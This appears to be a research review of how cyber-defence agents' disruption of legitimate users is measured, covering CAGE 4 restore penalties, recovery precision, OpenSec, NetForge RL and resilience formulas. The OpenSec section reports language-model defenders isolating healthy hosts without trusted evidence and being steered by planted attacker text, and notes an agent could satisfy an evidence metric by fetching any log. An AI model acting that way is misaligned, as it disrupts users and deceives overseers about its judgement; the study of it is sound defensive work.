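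The simulator deducts one point for each Restore, which a comment in its code describes as a flat penalty for the host's downtime. The reward tables in the benchmark's official documentation don't list this penalty, so a reader of those tables would assume that the score depends only on what the attacker and the simulated users experience.

| Per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
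| Total loss | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |
| Restore charge | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
| All other losses | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.63 |

The restore charge makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's, and accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between them. With their behaviour unchanged, the two defenders would be about 11 points apart without the charge and about 91 points apart with a charge of two points per restore. H-MARL Expert's apparent superiority therefore depends heavily on the value chosen for this charge in the simulator.

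The difference still matters. H-MARL Expert has slightly lower losses elsewhere with fewer than half as many restores, which most operators would prefer. But Rice and colleagues point out that the split shows only where points are lost and doesn't explain why KEEP restores more often. Restores also have benefits that appear elsewhere in the score. A defender that does nothing loses about 6,593 points per episode, so a penalty of 77 points is small compared with the losses that defending the network prevents.

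The restore charge's share of the loss also depends on the attacker. Rice and colleagues built a harsher attacker that gains root access faster and concentrates on disrupting services. Against it, KEEP's loss rises to about 1,116 points and H-MARL Expert's to about 843, but they carry out about 74 and 41 restores per episode, close to their usual numbers, so the charge falls to 6.6% and 4.9% of their losses. A large share can therefore mean that the defender restores often or that it loses little in other ways, and the restore count is needed to tell which.

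KEEP's 77 restores amount to about one every six or seven steps for the whole team of five agents, far below the rates in MiniCAGE. But each restore takes five steps, so together they occupy about 15% of the agents' available time. KEEP also carries out an average of 102.6 Removes per episode, which the score does not directly reflect because they carry no penalty.

Published counts can also reveal problems with a score. HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender, has a reported loss of 146.2 points, but its action table lists 232.5 restores per episode, which alone would lose it 232.5 points. Rice and colleagues conclude that either the reported reward leaves out the penalty for restores, or the scored runs involved far fewer restores than the table lists. They recommend reporting the number of restores beside every score, in an extra column.

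### Restraint without a restore penalty

A second CAGE 4 study shows that agents with similar scores can differ in how active they are. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents TERLA, a defender that works on networks of different sizes. TERLA chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule then uses the available alerts to pick the machine. Ordinary PPO agents must choose both the action and the machine from a much longer list.

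Over 100 episodes, TERLA agents lost an average of 2,773 points and ordinary PPO agents lost 2,825, a difference well within the variation between episodes. But TERLA agents acted only 6–7% of the time, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO agents. Restore was the TERLA agents' most common action, yet they used it less often overall than the other agents that took actions.

TERLA agents learned this restraint from a simplified reward with no restore penalty, which supports Bates and colleagues' claim that agents don't need a penalty to use restores sparingly. But Dudman and Bull also trained PPO agents on the simplified reward without TERLA's method of choosing machines. Those agents restored machines and blocked traffic more, and lost 6,300 points, almost as many as a defender that did nothing. Both designs used the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The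 ability to direct a restore at a machine with alerts probably matters more.

TERLA and ordinary PPO both defend far worse than KEEP, so this result may not apply to stronger agents. CAGE 4 discards any new action an agent requests while it is busy, and Dudman and Bull don't say whether their figure for ordinary PPO agents includes these discarded requests. If it does, part of the difference in activity comes from how they counted.

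### Prices written by a language model

Changing the penalties for actions can also alter how often agents use decoys. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found this in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, using Cyberwheel, another cyber gym, with a network of 15 hosts. The defender could place a decoy host, remove one or do nothing. Decoy hosts take up resources but don't interrupt users the way a restore does, so this study is more about the mix of defensive actions than about disruption.

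The researchers described the gym to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it for rewards that would make the defender more proactive. They then asked for a second version in which decoys still carried some penalty. The table gives the immediate reward for each action and, in brackets, any amount that recurs at later steps.

| Action | Baseline | Proactive 1 | Proactive 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
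| Place a decoy | −20 | +20 (+2) | −5 (−0.5) |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10 (−2) | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 (−1) | −5 (−1) |

The model also generated two sets of values for the attacker's actions, one for an "aggressive" attacker and one for a "stealthy" one. The attacker followed the same scripted strategy in both cases. Only the defender's penalties for the attacker's actions changed, so these comparisons also test the effect of changing the penalties.

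Mukherjee and colleagues tested the trained defenders in 50 episodes of 100 steps and measured their actions up to the attacker's first impact. With the first proactive reward, decoy placements made up 39.5% of the defender's actions in the aggressive case and 35.1% in the stealthy case. With the second, they made up 22.4% and 34.2%. Raising the penalties for the attacker's early successes coincided with a larger share of decoy placements under one reward and a smaller share under the other, which a designer could not easily have predicted from the reward values.

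More decoys did not reliably delay the attacker. As a cautious measure, Mukherjee and colleagues used the number of steps the attacker needed in at least 95% of episodes. In the aggressive case, the attacker needed 12 steps against the first proactive defender and 15 against the second, which placed far fewer decoys. In the stealthy case, the two defenders placed decoys at almost the same rate, but the attacker needed 13 steps against the first and 18 against the second. When the attacker's actions had their baseline values, the baseline defender delayed the attacker longest, at 15 steps compared with 11 for both proactive versions.

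These delays are rough estimates because the slowest 95% of 50 episodes excludes only the two or three fastest attacks, so a few unusually fast ones could change the result. The study also does not report repeated training runs, so chance in training may explain some differences in the action mix. The stealthy case is still a useful example of two defenders taking an action equally often with different results, perhaps because they place their decoys at different times or in different subnets.

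## Whether costly actions were justified

A count of restores doesn't show whether the defender wiped infected machines or healthy ones. Judging a costly action requires knowing both whether the machine was compromised and whether the agent had evidence that it was. These can differ, for example when a healthy machine shows signs of compromise.

An agent can take the right action without evidence that it is needed. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moves first, the SP agents that restore a node at every step choose a compromised one about 90% of the time, although their observations always show a clean network. They have learned how often attacks come and restore nodes without waiting for signs of a particular attack.

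An agent can also have evidence for an action and still be wrong to take it. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for defining the conditions under which defence agents may act alone, describes a hypothetical agent that mistakes mass file renaming on a critical server for ransomware. It isolates the server, which disrupts a customer-facing service. The renaming is part of an approved bulk migration, but nobody has given the agent the schedule. The proposed remedies include requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment and suspending the agent's authority after repeated mistakes on the same class of machine.

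### Useful and wasted recoveries

For the first question, researchers can compare each action with the simulator's record of where the attacker was. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, introduced H-MARL and proposed a set of such measures for CAGE 4. They call a recovery, meaning a Restore or a Remove, useful if it hits an infected machine (a true positive, TP) and wasted if it hits a clean one (a false positive, FP). Recovery precision is the useful share:

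precision = TP / (TP + FP)

H-MARL Expert makes 6.07 useful and 2.2 wasted recoveries per episode in their results, so its precision is 6.07 / 8.27 = 0.73.

They also report the share of hosts with no attacker present (clean hosts), the average number of consecutive steps a machine stays compromised (time to recover) and the number of successful Impacts. They compare four defenders. In H-MARL Expert, a fixed rule chooses between investigating and recovering, and trained sub-policies pick the specific action. H-MARL Meta learns that top-level choice instead, using sub-policies that are already trained. H-MARL Collective learns both levels at once, and MARL Decentralized gives each agent a single ordinary policy. The figures are averages over 100 episodes against the standard attacker.

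| Defender | Clean hosts | Time to recover (steps) | Useful recoveries | Wasted recoveries | Precision | Impacts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | 0.81 | 44.8 | 6.07 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −129.5 |
| H-MARL Meta | 0.77 | 62.6 | 5.79 | 3.74 | 0.61 | 1.14 | −181.6 |
| H-MARL Collective | 0.85 | 35.5 | 3.41 | 5.79 | 0.37 | 1.93 | −255.6 |
| MARL Decentralized | 0.77 | 56.1 | 10.45 | 27.99 | 0.27 | 1.54 | −180.0 |

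Reward does not clearly favour either H-MARL Meta or MARL Decentralized. Their rewards differ by less than two points, and each has a standard deviation of more than 65 points across episodes. But the decentralized agents waste about 28 recoveries, while Meta wastes fewer than four. Singh and colleagues conclude that Meta is the more effective defence, partly because it has fewer Impacts. The two are close on the other security measures, and the decentralized agents clear infections slightly faster. Meta's main advantage is therefore that it interrupts far fewer healthy machines.

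Precision and reward also rank some defenders in opposite orders. H-MARL Collective is more precise than MARL Decentralized, but its reward is about 76 points lower. Of the four defenders, it has the most clean hosts and the shortest time to recover, but also the most Impacts and the worst reward, so a defender can evidently keep most machines clean and still fail to protect the most important service.

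All four defenders received the same enriched observations, which included a memory of past alerts, malicious files found by the Analyse action, and attackers' contacts with decoys, so their precision differs because of how they use this information. Singh and colleagues credit Expert's high precision to its fixed rule, which allows a recovery only when such indicators are present. This is plausible, although the defenders also differ in how they were trained, and no experiment removed only the rule.

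Expert's useful and wasted recoveries add up to 8.27 per episode, but Rice and colleagues recorded about 37 Restores alone for the released version of the same defender. Five times 8.27 is about 41, so the published counts may be averages for each of the five agents. Precision would be the same either way, but direct comparisons of recovery counts could be off by a factor of five.

### Criterion, base rate and volume

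Precision depends on what counts as correct. Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's Restores in CAGE 4 by two criteria. A Restore is correct by the true state if the attacker was on the machine one step before the Restore finished. It is correct by remembered alerts if the agent's observations had named that machine since the agent last restored it or removed malware from it. The second criterion imitates the memory that H-MARL and the winning CAGE 4 entry keep, because the gym reports each alert only once.

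| KEEP's action | Correct by true state | Correct by remembered alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| Remove | 24.1% | 53.9% |

KEEP makes about 77 Restores per episode, so by the true state about 35 are on compromised machines and 42 on clean ones. The difference between the two columns means at least 26% of its Restores are on machines with a remembered alert but no attacker. Some of these alerts are false alarms that the simulated users set off by design. Others may have been accurate when they were raised, since an alert stays in memory until the agent acts on the machine, even if the attacker has left.

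A remembered alert is weak evidence that the attacker is on a machine. In related runs against the standard attacker, a similar memory flagged machines 38% of the time, but the attacker was present on only 28.5% of flagged machines, compared with 20.8% of all defended machines. The criterion also favours slow defenders, because a defender that rarely clears machines builds up a longer list of flagged ones and is more likely to act on one of them. Rice and colleagues note that their reconstruction counts the echo of an agent's own last action as an alert, so the 71.6% figure may be too high.

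Neither criterion fully tests an agent's judgement. A sensible response to a convincing false alarm counts as a mistake when checked against the true state, and acting on a stale alert counts as justified when checked against remembered alerts. An operator who wants to know how many healthy machines the agent interrupts needs the figure based on the true state. The figure based on remembered alerts is more useful for checking whether the agent responds to what it observes.

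Whether a Restore counts as justified also depends on when the evaluator checks the machine's state. A Restore takes five steps in CAGE 4, so the attacker may arrive or leave between the agent's decision and the end of the action. Rice and colleagues first used the state recorded just after each Restore finished, when a successful Restore had already cleaned the machine. This counted every success as a mistake, and KEEP's measured precision was below 1% until they corrected the timing.

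Interpreting precision also requires a base rate, the share of the time that machines are compromised. Rice and colleagues measured it in host-steps (one machine during one step) and found the attacker present in 18.9% of host-steps on the machines the blue agents own. An agent that chose machines and moments at random would be right about that often, so KEEP's Restores are about 2.4 times as accurate as chance. Its Removes, at 24.1%, are barely better than chance. In the Yawning Titan example the base rate is 90%, so an agent could reach a precision of 0.9 there without any ability to detect attacks.

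The mix of actions can also change the result. Pooling Restores and Removes, as Singh and colleagues do, lowers KEEP's precision by the true state to 33.3%. Rice and colleagues ran Singh and colleagues' scoring script on H-MARL Expert and got 75.4%, close to the published 73%. Expert therefore looks far more precise than KEEP, although the two figures come from different scoring programs. H-MARL's program also counts a Remove as wrong if the attacker has root access, but applying that rule to KEEP could only lower its figure, so the rule doesn't explain the gap.

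Finally, precision does not measure how many actions a defender takes. A defender that restored one infected machine and ignored twenty others would have perfect precision. Taking too many actions can also ruin a score, as a rule-based defender in the same audit shows. The rule has access to the true state and requests a Restore whenever it finds a compromised machine. KEEP acts when the rule finds none. Together they reach a precision of 65.2%, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone, but lose 333 more points per episode than KEEP does.

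The combined defender scores low because the rule keeps sending restore requests to agents that are still busy. It sends about 402 per episode, of which only 74 run. The simulator discards the rest but still applies the one-point restore penalty to each. The combined defender loses 364 more points to restore penalties than KEEP alone, and without those penalties it would be about 31 points ahead. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of whether it restored the right machines.

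ACDZero, a defender that plans by searching possible sequences of actions, has a reported recovery precision of 71%, against 61% for KEEP. Rice and colleagues found no definition of a true positive for this comparison, and the 61% matches neither of the results they obtained for KEEP's Restores. The ten-point advantage is therefore hard to interpret.

### Language models with containment tools

CAGE 4 agents receive alerts automatically, so researchers have to reconstruct what evidence an agent had. That evidence is easier to observe in OpenSec, an incident-response simulator released in January 2026, because the agent must ask for each piece. Its defenders are general-purpose language models that choose actions after reading text, unlike the gym-trained policies discussed so far. Barnes (2026) describes the simulator and its results in *frontier security agents lack restraint*.

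In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches valuable data and tries to send it out. The defender has 15 steps. It can search logs, fetch an email or an alert, isolate a host, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit a final report. Only executed actions count towards the containment score, so the defender gets no credit for writing that it should isolate a host. Each piece of evidence is labelled untrusted, corroborated or verified. Every scenario includes text the attacker planted to steer the defender.

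OpenSec reports five main measures:

- The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent isolates, blocks or resets anything.
- The false positive rate is the share of episodes in which it does so to at least one wrong target.
- The evidence-gated action rate (EGAR) is the share of containment actions that follow a successful search for trusted evidence about the target.
- The time to first containment is the step at which the agent first takes such an action.
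- The blast radius is the number of wrong containment actions divided by the number of correct ones.

Barnes first tested four models from late 2025 in 40 episodes each and added four more in February 2026.

| Model | Tested | Containment rate | False positive rate | EGAR | First containment (step) | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | January | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 0.45 |
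| DeepSeek v3.2 | January | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | January | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.6 | February | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 | 0.79 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | February | 97.5% | 60.0% | 35.2% | 4.3 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February | 52.5% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 10.6 | 0.69 |

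According to Barnes, every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, but the models also acted against unrelated targets. The false positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment, not the share of containments that were wrong. GPT-5.2's rate was 82.5%, or 33 of 40 episodes. Its blast radius of 0.45 means that it took 45 wrong actions for every 100 correct ones, which is a precision of 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 0.69.

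Sonnet 4.5, with a blast radius of 0.44, has almost the same precision, assuming OpenSec calculated the ratio from total counts and not as an average over episodes. If so, the models with the highest and lowest false positive rates in the January group were about equally accurate per action.

Much of Sonnet 4.5's apparent restraint comes from the 15 of 40 episodes in which it took no containment action. The attacker reached the final stage in all 15. In the 25 episodes in which it did act, it made a false positive in 18, or 72%. The equivalent figures are 70% for DeepSeek v3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 Flash and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Counting only episodes with some containment reduces the gap between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 from 37.5 points to about 10.

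GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the machine that the attacker would use for the next stage, and it blocked harmless domains whose names suggested billing or human resources. OpenSec counts both as errors, but isolating the machine is easier to defend, and some human responders might do it as a precaution. Barnes attributes the errors to habits learned in pretraining, since the model took 62.5% of its containment actions without first finding trusted evidence about the target. That explanation fits the errors, but the test doesn't establish that pretraining caused them.

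### Evidence that mentions a target

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest EGAR of the eight models, at 72.2%, but made a false positive in 92.5% of episodes. GPT-5.2 Codex looked for evidence half as often and had the smallest blast radius. Checking for evidence and choosing the right target are therefore separate abilities, at least as OpenSec measures them.

An action qualifies under EGAR if the agent has already fetched trusted evidence about the target, for example by searching logs that mention it. The evidence doesn't have to show that the target is compromised, so an agent could satisfy the measure by reading a routine log entry about a healthy server and then isolating that server. A high EGAR therefore doesn't establish that an agent's actions were justified, although a low one is good evidence that the agent acts without checking. The remembered-alert criterion in CAGE 4 has a similar weakness,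 because an alert can remain long after the reason for it has gone.

The requirement for trusted evidence matters because attackers can write some of what a defender reads. OpenSec counts a violation when an agent's action contains material that appeared only in planted text, such as a domain name from a fake security advisory. Planted text that resembled ordinary security records caused violations in 20% of Sonnet 4.5's episodes, 25% of GPT-5.2's and 45% of Opus 4.6's. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in at most 7.5% of episodes. An attacker who can provoke such actions could use the defender to take down healthy systems, so whether an action was justified depends partly on where the evidence came from.

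### Why the most restrained model had the lowest reward

Among the four models in the January group, Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a false positive and also the lowest reward. OpenSec gives one point for each correct containment action and deducts half a point for each wrong one. Its leaderboard, OpenSec (2026), caps these deductions at one point for each type of action. An agent loses no points for failing to contain the attack.

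Suppose that one host in an episode is truly compromised. The containment part of the reward for isolating hosts is then:

| Hosts the agent isolates | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The compromised host only | 1 | 1 |
| The compromised host and one healthy host | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The compromised host and ten healthy hosts | 1 − 1 (capped) | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One healthy host only | −0.5 | −0.5 |

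An agent that isolates every machine scores as well as one that isolates none, and an agent that takes the correct action and makes one mistake scores higher. Barnes writes that incorrect containment lowers the score more than inaction, but this is true only when the agent misses the real target. The models usually contained the real target, so acting quickly and broadly was a good way to earn reward. In the 15 episodes where Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing, it earned no containment reward and lost 0.1 points for each of its 11 to 15 investigation steps.

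Barnes deliberately left missed containment unpenalised, reasoning that agents could otherwise earn high rewards by containing everything, including the right target. The cap weakens that protection because it adds no penalty for the third and later mistakes of the same type. Barnes did not test equal penalties for wrong and missed containment. That test would help show how much of the ranking depends on this choice.

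In a preliminary experiment, Barnes used the same reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The trained model took a containment action in 75% of episodes and made a false positive in 70%. Barnes concludes that training made the model act more often without making it more accurate. However, Barnes compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5, not with Qwen3-4B before training, so the experiment doesn't establish what training changed.

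Barnes suggests adding EGAR to the reward so that agents learn to check before they act. This could help with agents that skip the search. But an agent could learn to fetch any trusted log that mentions its intended target and then proceed as before. Sonnet 4.6's results suggest this is a real risk. A reward for checking would probably need to depend on what the evidence shows about the target.

### Small samples and no human baseline

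Forty episodes per model are enough to distinguish the highest false positive rate from the lowest, but not to rank the models in between. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson) is about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2 and 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek v3.2's interval, 50% to 78%, overlaps both. These intervals assume that the episodes are independent. Barnes refers to 40 scenarios per model but lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at this level of difficulty. If the models were given some scenarios twice, the real uncertainty is larger.

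The test conditions also differed between models. OpenSec's leaderboard lists a limit of 600 tokens (short pieces of text) per response and each service's default reasoning settings. Kimi K2.5 therefore reasoned at length before answering, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did no separate reasoning. The results apply to these models at their default settings, and the models might do better with more reasoning.

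No human responders took the same test, and Barnes based the labels "uncalibrated" and "partially calibrated" only on how the models behaved. A false positive in 45% of episodes may therefore be poor or fairly normal for someone who has 15 steps to stop an attack in progress. Every episode also contains an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would isolate machines on an ordinary day. In Barnes's example timelines, the attack advances whatever the defender does, so the benchmark can't measure whether a hasty isolation would do more harm than it might prevent.

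### Later tests of language models

The developers of most of these models have since released stronger ones, but later studies measure somewhat different tasks. *SIR-Bench* (April 2026) tests whether an agent can tell real incidents from false alarms in 794 cases based on 129 real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. Human analysts reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, so the study provides a human baseline, which OpenSec lacks, but only for judging alerts and not for containment.

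Those two rates illustrate why the base rate matters. Suppose an agent contained everything it judged to be real. Among 1,000 alerts, half of them real, it would act on about 486 real incidents and 133 false alarms, for a precision of 78%. If only one alert in ten were real, it would act on 97 real incidents and 239 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 29% even though its judgement was the same.

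*SecRespond* (July 2026) tested 23 language models on disk images from ten compromised cloud machines. The models reliably found problems that alerts had already exposed but struggled to find silent intrusions, and none produced a complete diagnosis and repair plan for any of the machines. Because the benchmark scores written reports and plans, its results are better evidence about missed compromises than about needless disruption.

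*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) examines which alerts reach human analysts. It simulates the infrastructure of a very large technology company, including harmless activity that resembles attacks. A complete detection system with Google's Gemini 4 as its last stage kept 61% of the attacks in three simulated environments, with 5.8 false positives a day, and 57% in three new ones. Each false positive is an alert that an analyst has to read, so the rate measures wasted attention rather than needless disruption, such as an agent isolating a machine without good reason.

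Canale also found the opposite error when language models could close alerts. The models removed 90% of the false positives they saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. In the complete system, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and left Gemini 4 to judge only some of the others. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks it judged in the first three environments and four in the new ones. How often a language model dismisses attacks may therefore depend as much on the decisions it is allowed to make as on its ability to recognise them.

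## What legitimate users lose

A restore can interrupt someone's work whether or not it was justified. Restoring an idle workstation at night may affect nobody, while restoring a hospital's admissions server at noon could hold up every ward that relies on it, including staff whose own machines the defender never touched. Cost-weighted counts capture part of this difference, but their weights are fixed in advance and don't reflect the time of day, the number of people connected or whether a second server can take over. Researchers can instead measure disruption directly by recording what users try to do and how often they fail.

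### Preventing compromise by shutting the network down

An agent can stop an attacker from spreading by isolating every machine. It then has an excellent ground truth score and no restores, but nobody can do any work that needs the network.

A gym without simulated users can't detect the harm to users because nothing in it depends on healthy machines being available. A fixed penalty for each isolation doesn't solve this, because the penalty is the same whether a machine is cut off for one step or for the rest of the episode. Counting isolated machines would expose this particular agent's behaviour, but it wouldn't measure how much work its users lost.

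Simulated users provide the missing information by trying to use machines and reach services, which fails if the defender has taken them offline. Hicks and colleagues recommend modelling these users on real logs where possible and having them also produce harmless anomalies that make detection harder. Simple scripted users could make the test too easy, since an agent might learn to restore machines only when the script leaves them idle. Hicks and colleagues also describe PrimAITE, a gym in which designers can specify which exchanges of information the network must support.

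### Failed work in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 penalises the defenders when its simulated users can't use the network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that this can happen because the attacker disrupts a system or because a defender blocks traffic or restores a machine. The penalties apply when a user's local work fails, when a user can't reach a service, and when the attacker gains access to a machine or carries out an Impact.

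The loss from a restore depends on what users do while it runs. If nobody needs the machine during that time, the defender loses only the flat one point for restoring it. If the machine is a server that several users try to reach, each failed attempt can add a further penalty.

The size of these penalties depends on the network zone and the phase of the mission. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) lists all tasks as low priority in phase 1. Only tasks in Deployed Network A are high priority in phase 2A, and only tasks in Deployed Network B are high priority in phase 2B. All other tasks stay low priority. The permitted connections between zones also change with the phase, so a traffic block that is correct in one phase can cut off legitimate users in the next.

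Weights based on mission priorities can reflect that the same restore matters more on one day of an operation than on another, which a fixed list of machine values can't. They also treat some users' work as less important, so a defender may score well by neglecting low-priority users. That is reasonable if the people running the mission agree with the priorities. The weights also put a user's failed task and an attacker's access on one scale, so a defender can make up for locking users out by keeping attackers out.

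A combined penalty is a reasonable measure of harm, since users lose just as much whichever side locks them out. It is less useful for working out how to improve a defender. Apart from the restore penalty, the losses that Rice and colleagues recorded for KEEP and H-MARL Expert combine failures that either side may have caused. Running the same defenders with an attacker that does nothing would help to separate the causes, because the defender would then be responsible for any failed work not due to ordinary faults. Researchers could also report the number of failed tasks in each zone, which an operator could interpret without accepting the gym's weights.

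### Uptime and isolated machines in NetForge RL

NetForge RL, which Jankowski introduced in April 2026, measures disruption without simulating individual users. Its figures for service uptime, isolated machines and time to containment are most useful together. An agent that isolates every machine immediately would have an excellent time to containment, but low uptime and a high count of isolated machines.

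Jankowski calculates the measures only over machines that exist. This matters because the simulator always has 100 slots for machines but fills only 15 to 30 of them. Suppose uptime is the share of machines in service, and a defender isolates 10 of 20 real machines. Uptime is then 50%, but it would be 90% if the 80 empty slots counted as working machines.

Jankowski tested three scripted attackers against a rule-based defender, using ten random starts and 150 time steps:

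| Attacker | Compromised machines, mean | Service uptime |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 0 | About 100% |
| Rule-based, without reconnaissance | 0 | 100% |
| Scripted attack chain, with reconnaissance | 2.3 | 90.4% |

The first two attackers achieve nothing, the second because it never discovers a machine's services, which the simulator requires before an attacker can exploit them. Uptime stays at about 100% against both, even though the simulator adds harmless logins and other background events to the defender's logs. This suggests that the defender rarely shuts down working machines when no attack succeeds. Against the third attacker, uptime falls by 9.6 percentage points. The table doesn't show how much of this loss comes from the attacker's damage and how much from the defender's isolations, although the simulator's count of isolated machines could help to separate them.

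The background events make false alarms possible, but they are only log entries and don't represent people whose work can fail. Uptime therefore measures whether services are available, not whether anyone needed them, so an hour of lost service counts the same at midnight as at noon.

NetForge RL also has six tests of defensive skills, each scored from 0 to 1. One tests whether the defender avoids isolating clean machines, and another tests whether it protects an industrial machine from physical destruction. A defender that does nothing scores well on the first, as Jankowski's random defender shows, so that score means little without the others. The rule-based defender scores only 0.50 on a test that hides one true alert among equally severe false ones, because it isolates clean machines. It scores 0.79 when its alerts arrive late. These scores come from five random starts.

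All of these results are for scripted defenders. Jankowski trained one agent in a simplified version of the gym, and the agent's average reward rose from 0.13 to 0.71. That version replaces the logs with a single alert value per machine, so the run is evidence that an agent can learn from the reward, but not that a trained agent would keep services running in the full simulator.

The reward weights contain their own judgement about disruption. In the ransomware scenario, with its 5 points for a correct isolation and its 2-point penalty for a wrong one, isolating a machine that is compromised with probability p has a positive expected reward when

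5p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/7.

If we ignore the separate penalty for acting and any later effects, the agent should isolate a machine once it is about 29% sure the machine is compromised. That threshold might be sensible for a workstation during a ransomware outbreak, but few hospitals would accept it for a server that supports patient care. In the industrial scenarios, the far larger penalty for a destroyed controller gives the agent a strong reason to accept almost any disruption to prevent that loss. This could also be the wrong balance if cutting off a controller stops the plant.

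Jankowski also ranks attackers and defenders in a tournament that scores each match by uptime alone. A defender with 90% uptime gets 0.9 and the attacker gets 0.1. This ranking penalises a defender that shuts down the network, but an attacker who steals data without interrupting any service would appear to lose.

### Following operations through an attack

Average uptime doesn't show when services failed or whether they recovered. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, divide an attack into intervals and calculate the loss in each. They apply this to an extended version of CAGE 2 in which employees submit their hours and retrieve payslips through three critical servers: an authentication server, a database and a web server.

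Their formula for the drop in resilience during an interval is

drop = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ (number of impacts on service j) × cost(i, j).

Here i is one of the organisation's goals (confidentiality, availability or integrity), and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. cost(i, j) is the harm to goal i when the attacker disrupts service j. Cadet and colleagues then divide the drop by its largest possible value in the interval, so that 0 means no loss and 1 means that at every step the attacker disrupted the service whose disruption causes the most harm.

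In one attack on a defender trained with PPO, the attacker disrupted the web server 126 times. Suppose that each disruption has a cost of 1 for availability and 1 for integrity, and does not affect confidentiality. With equal weights for the three goals, the web server's contribution before scaling is

126 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 84.

Cadet and colleagues also tried a weight of 0.8 for availability and 0.1 for each of the other goals. The contribution then rises to 126 × 0.9, or about 113, although the attack is the same. An online shop might prefer these weights, while a company protecting trade secrets might give confidentiality most of the weight.

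The choice of costs can also change the scaled loss when the damage stays the same. When Cadet and colleagues doubled the cost of the authentication server, the PPO defender's scaled loss fell. They explain that this defender protects the authentication server well. But the formula also divides by a larger maximum when one server's cost rises, so the same damage to the web server produces a smaller scaled loss. Resilience figures are therefore comparable only if researchers calculated them with the same weights and costs.

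Cadet and colleagues compared five defenders over 100 episodes:

| Defender | How it works | Impacts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-RD | Trained; recovers machines that show signs of compromise and otherwise favours decoys | 2 |
| Blue-R | Trained; recovers machines that show signs of compromise | 29 |
| PPO | Trained without these rules | 99 |
| Restore | Scripted; cleans some suspicious machines | 837 |
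| Monitor | Scripted; only collects alerts | 964 |

The resilience measure ranked the defenders in the same order, including when the researchers averaged it over five network layouts. Its main addition is to show how service changes during an attack. The PPO defender typically suffers heavy disruption early and then partly recovers, while the scripted Restore defender never regains the service it loses. An operator would treat these failures differently, since a temporary outage may call for a backup system and a permanent one for a better defender.

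However, the formula counts only the attacker's impacts, not the disruption the defender causes. Suppose a defender restores the database server in 50 out of 100 steps and the attacker never disrupts it. Employees can't retrieve their payslips half the time, but the resilience drop is zero. This matters most for Blue-R and Blue-RD, because their rules tell them to take recovery actions whenever they find signs of compromise. They may well be the best defenders of the five, but the resilience results don't show that they are best for the employees.

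Researchers could fix this by counting every step in which a service is unavailable, whoever caused it. In the example, with equal weights for the three goals and a cost of 1, the scaled drop would be 50 × 1/3 ÷ 100, or about 0.17. With a weight of 0.8 for availability, it would be 0.40.

### Acting quickly on live systems

Security agencies face the same conflict between stopping attackers and keeping services running. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed it in September 2026 in *One does not simply defend agentically*. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues there that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Attackers' problems are mostly technical, such as whether an exploit exists for a given weakness.

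Chismon also argues, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A mistaken defensive action also affects a live system, whereas a failed attack may achieve nothing. For example, a patch can take down remote access, or a firewall rule can break a business function. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still unsolved.

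In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a product that protects computers from attacks, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Falcon crashed when it read a defective file in the update, and no learned agent was involved. The case shows how much damage a defensive product can do to working systems, but it is not evidence of how often a trained defender would choose the wrong action.

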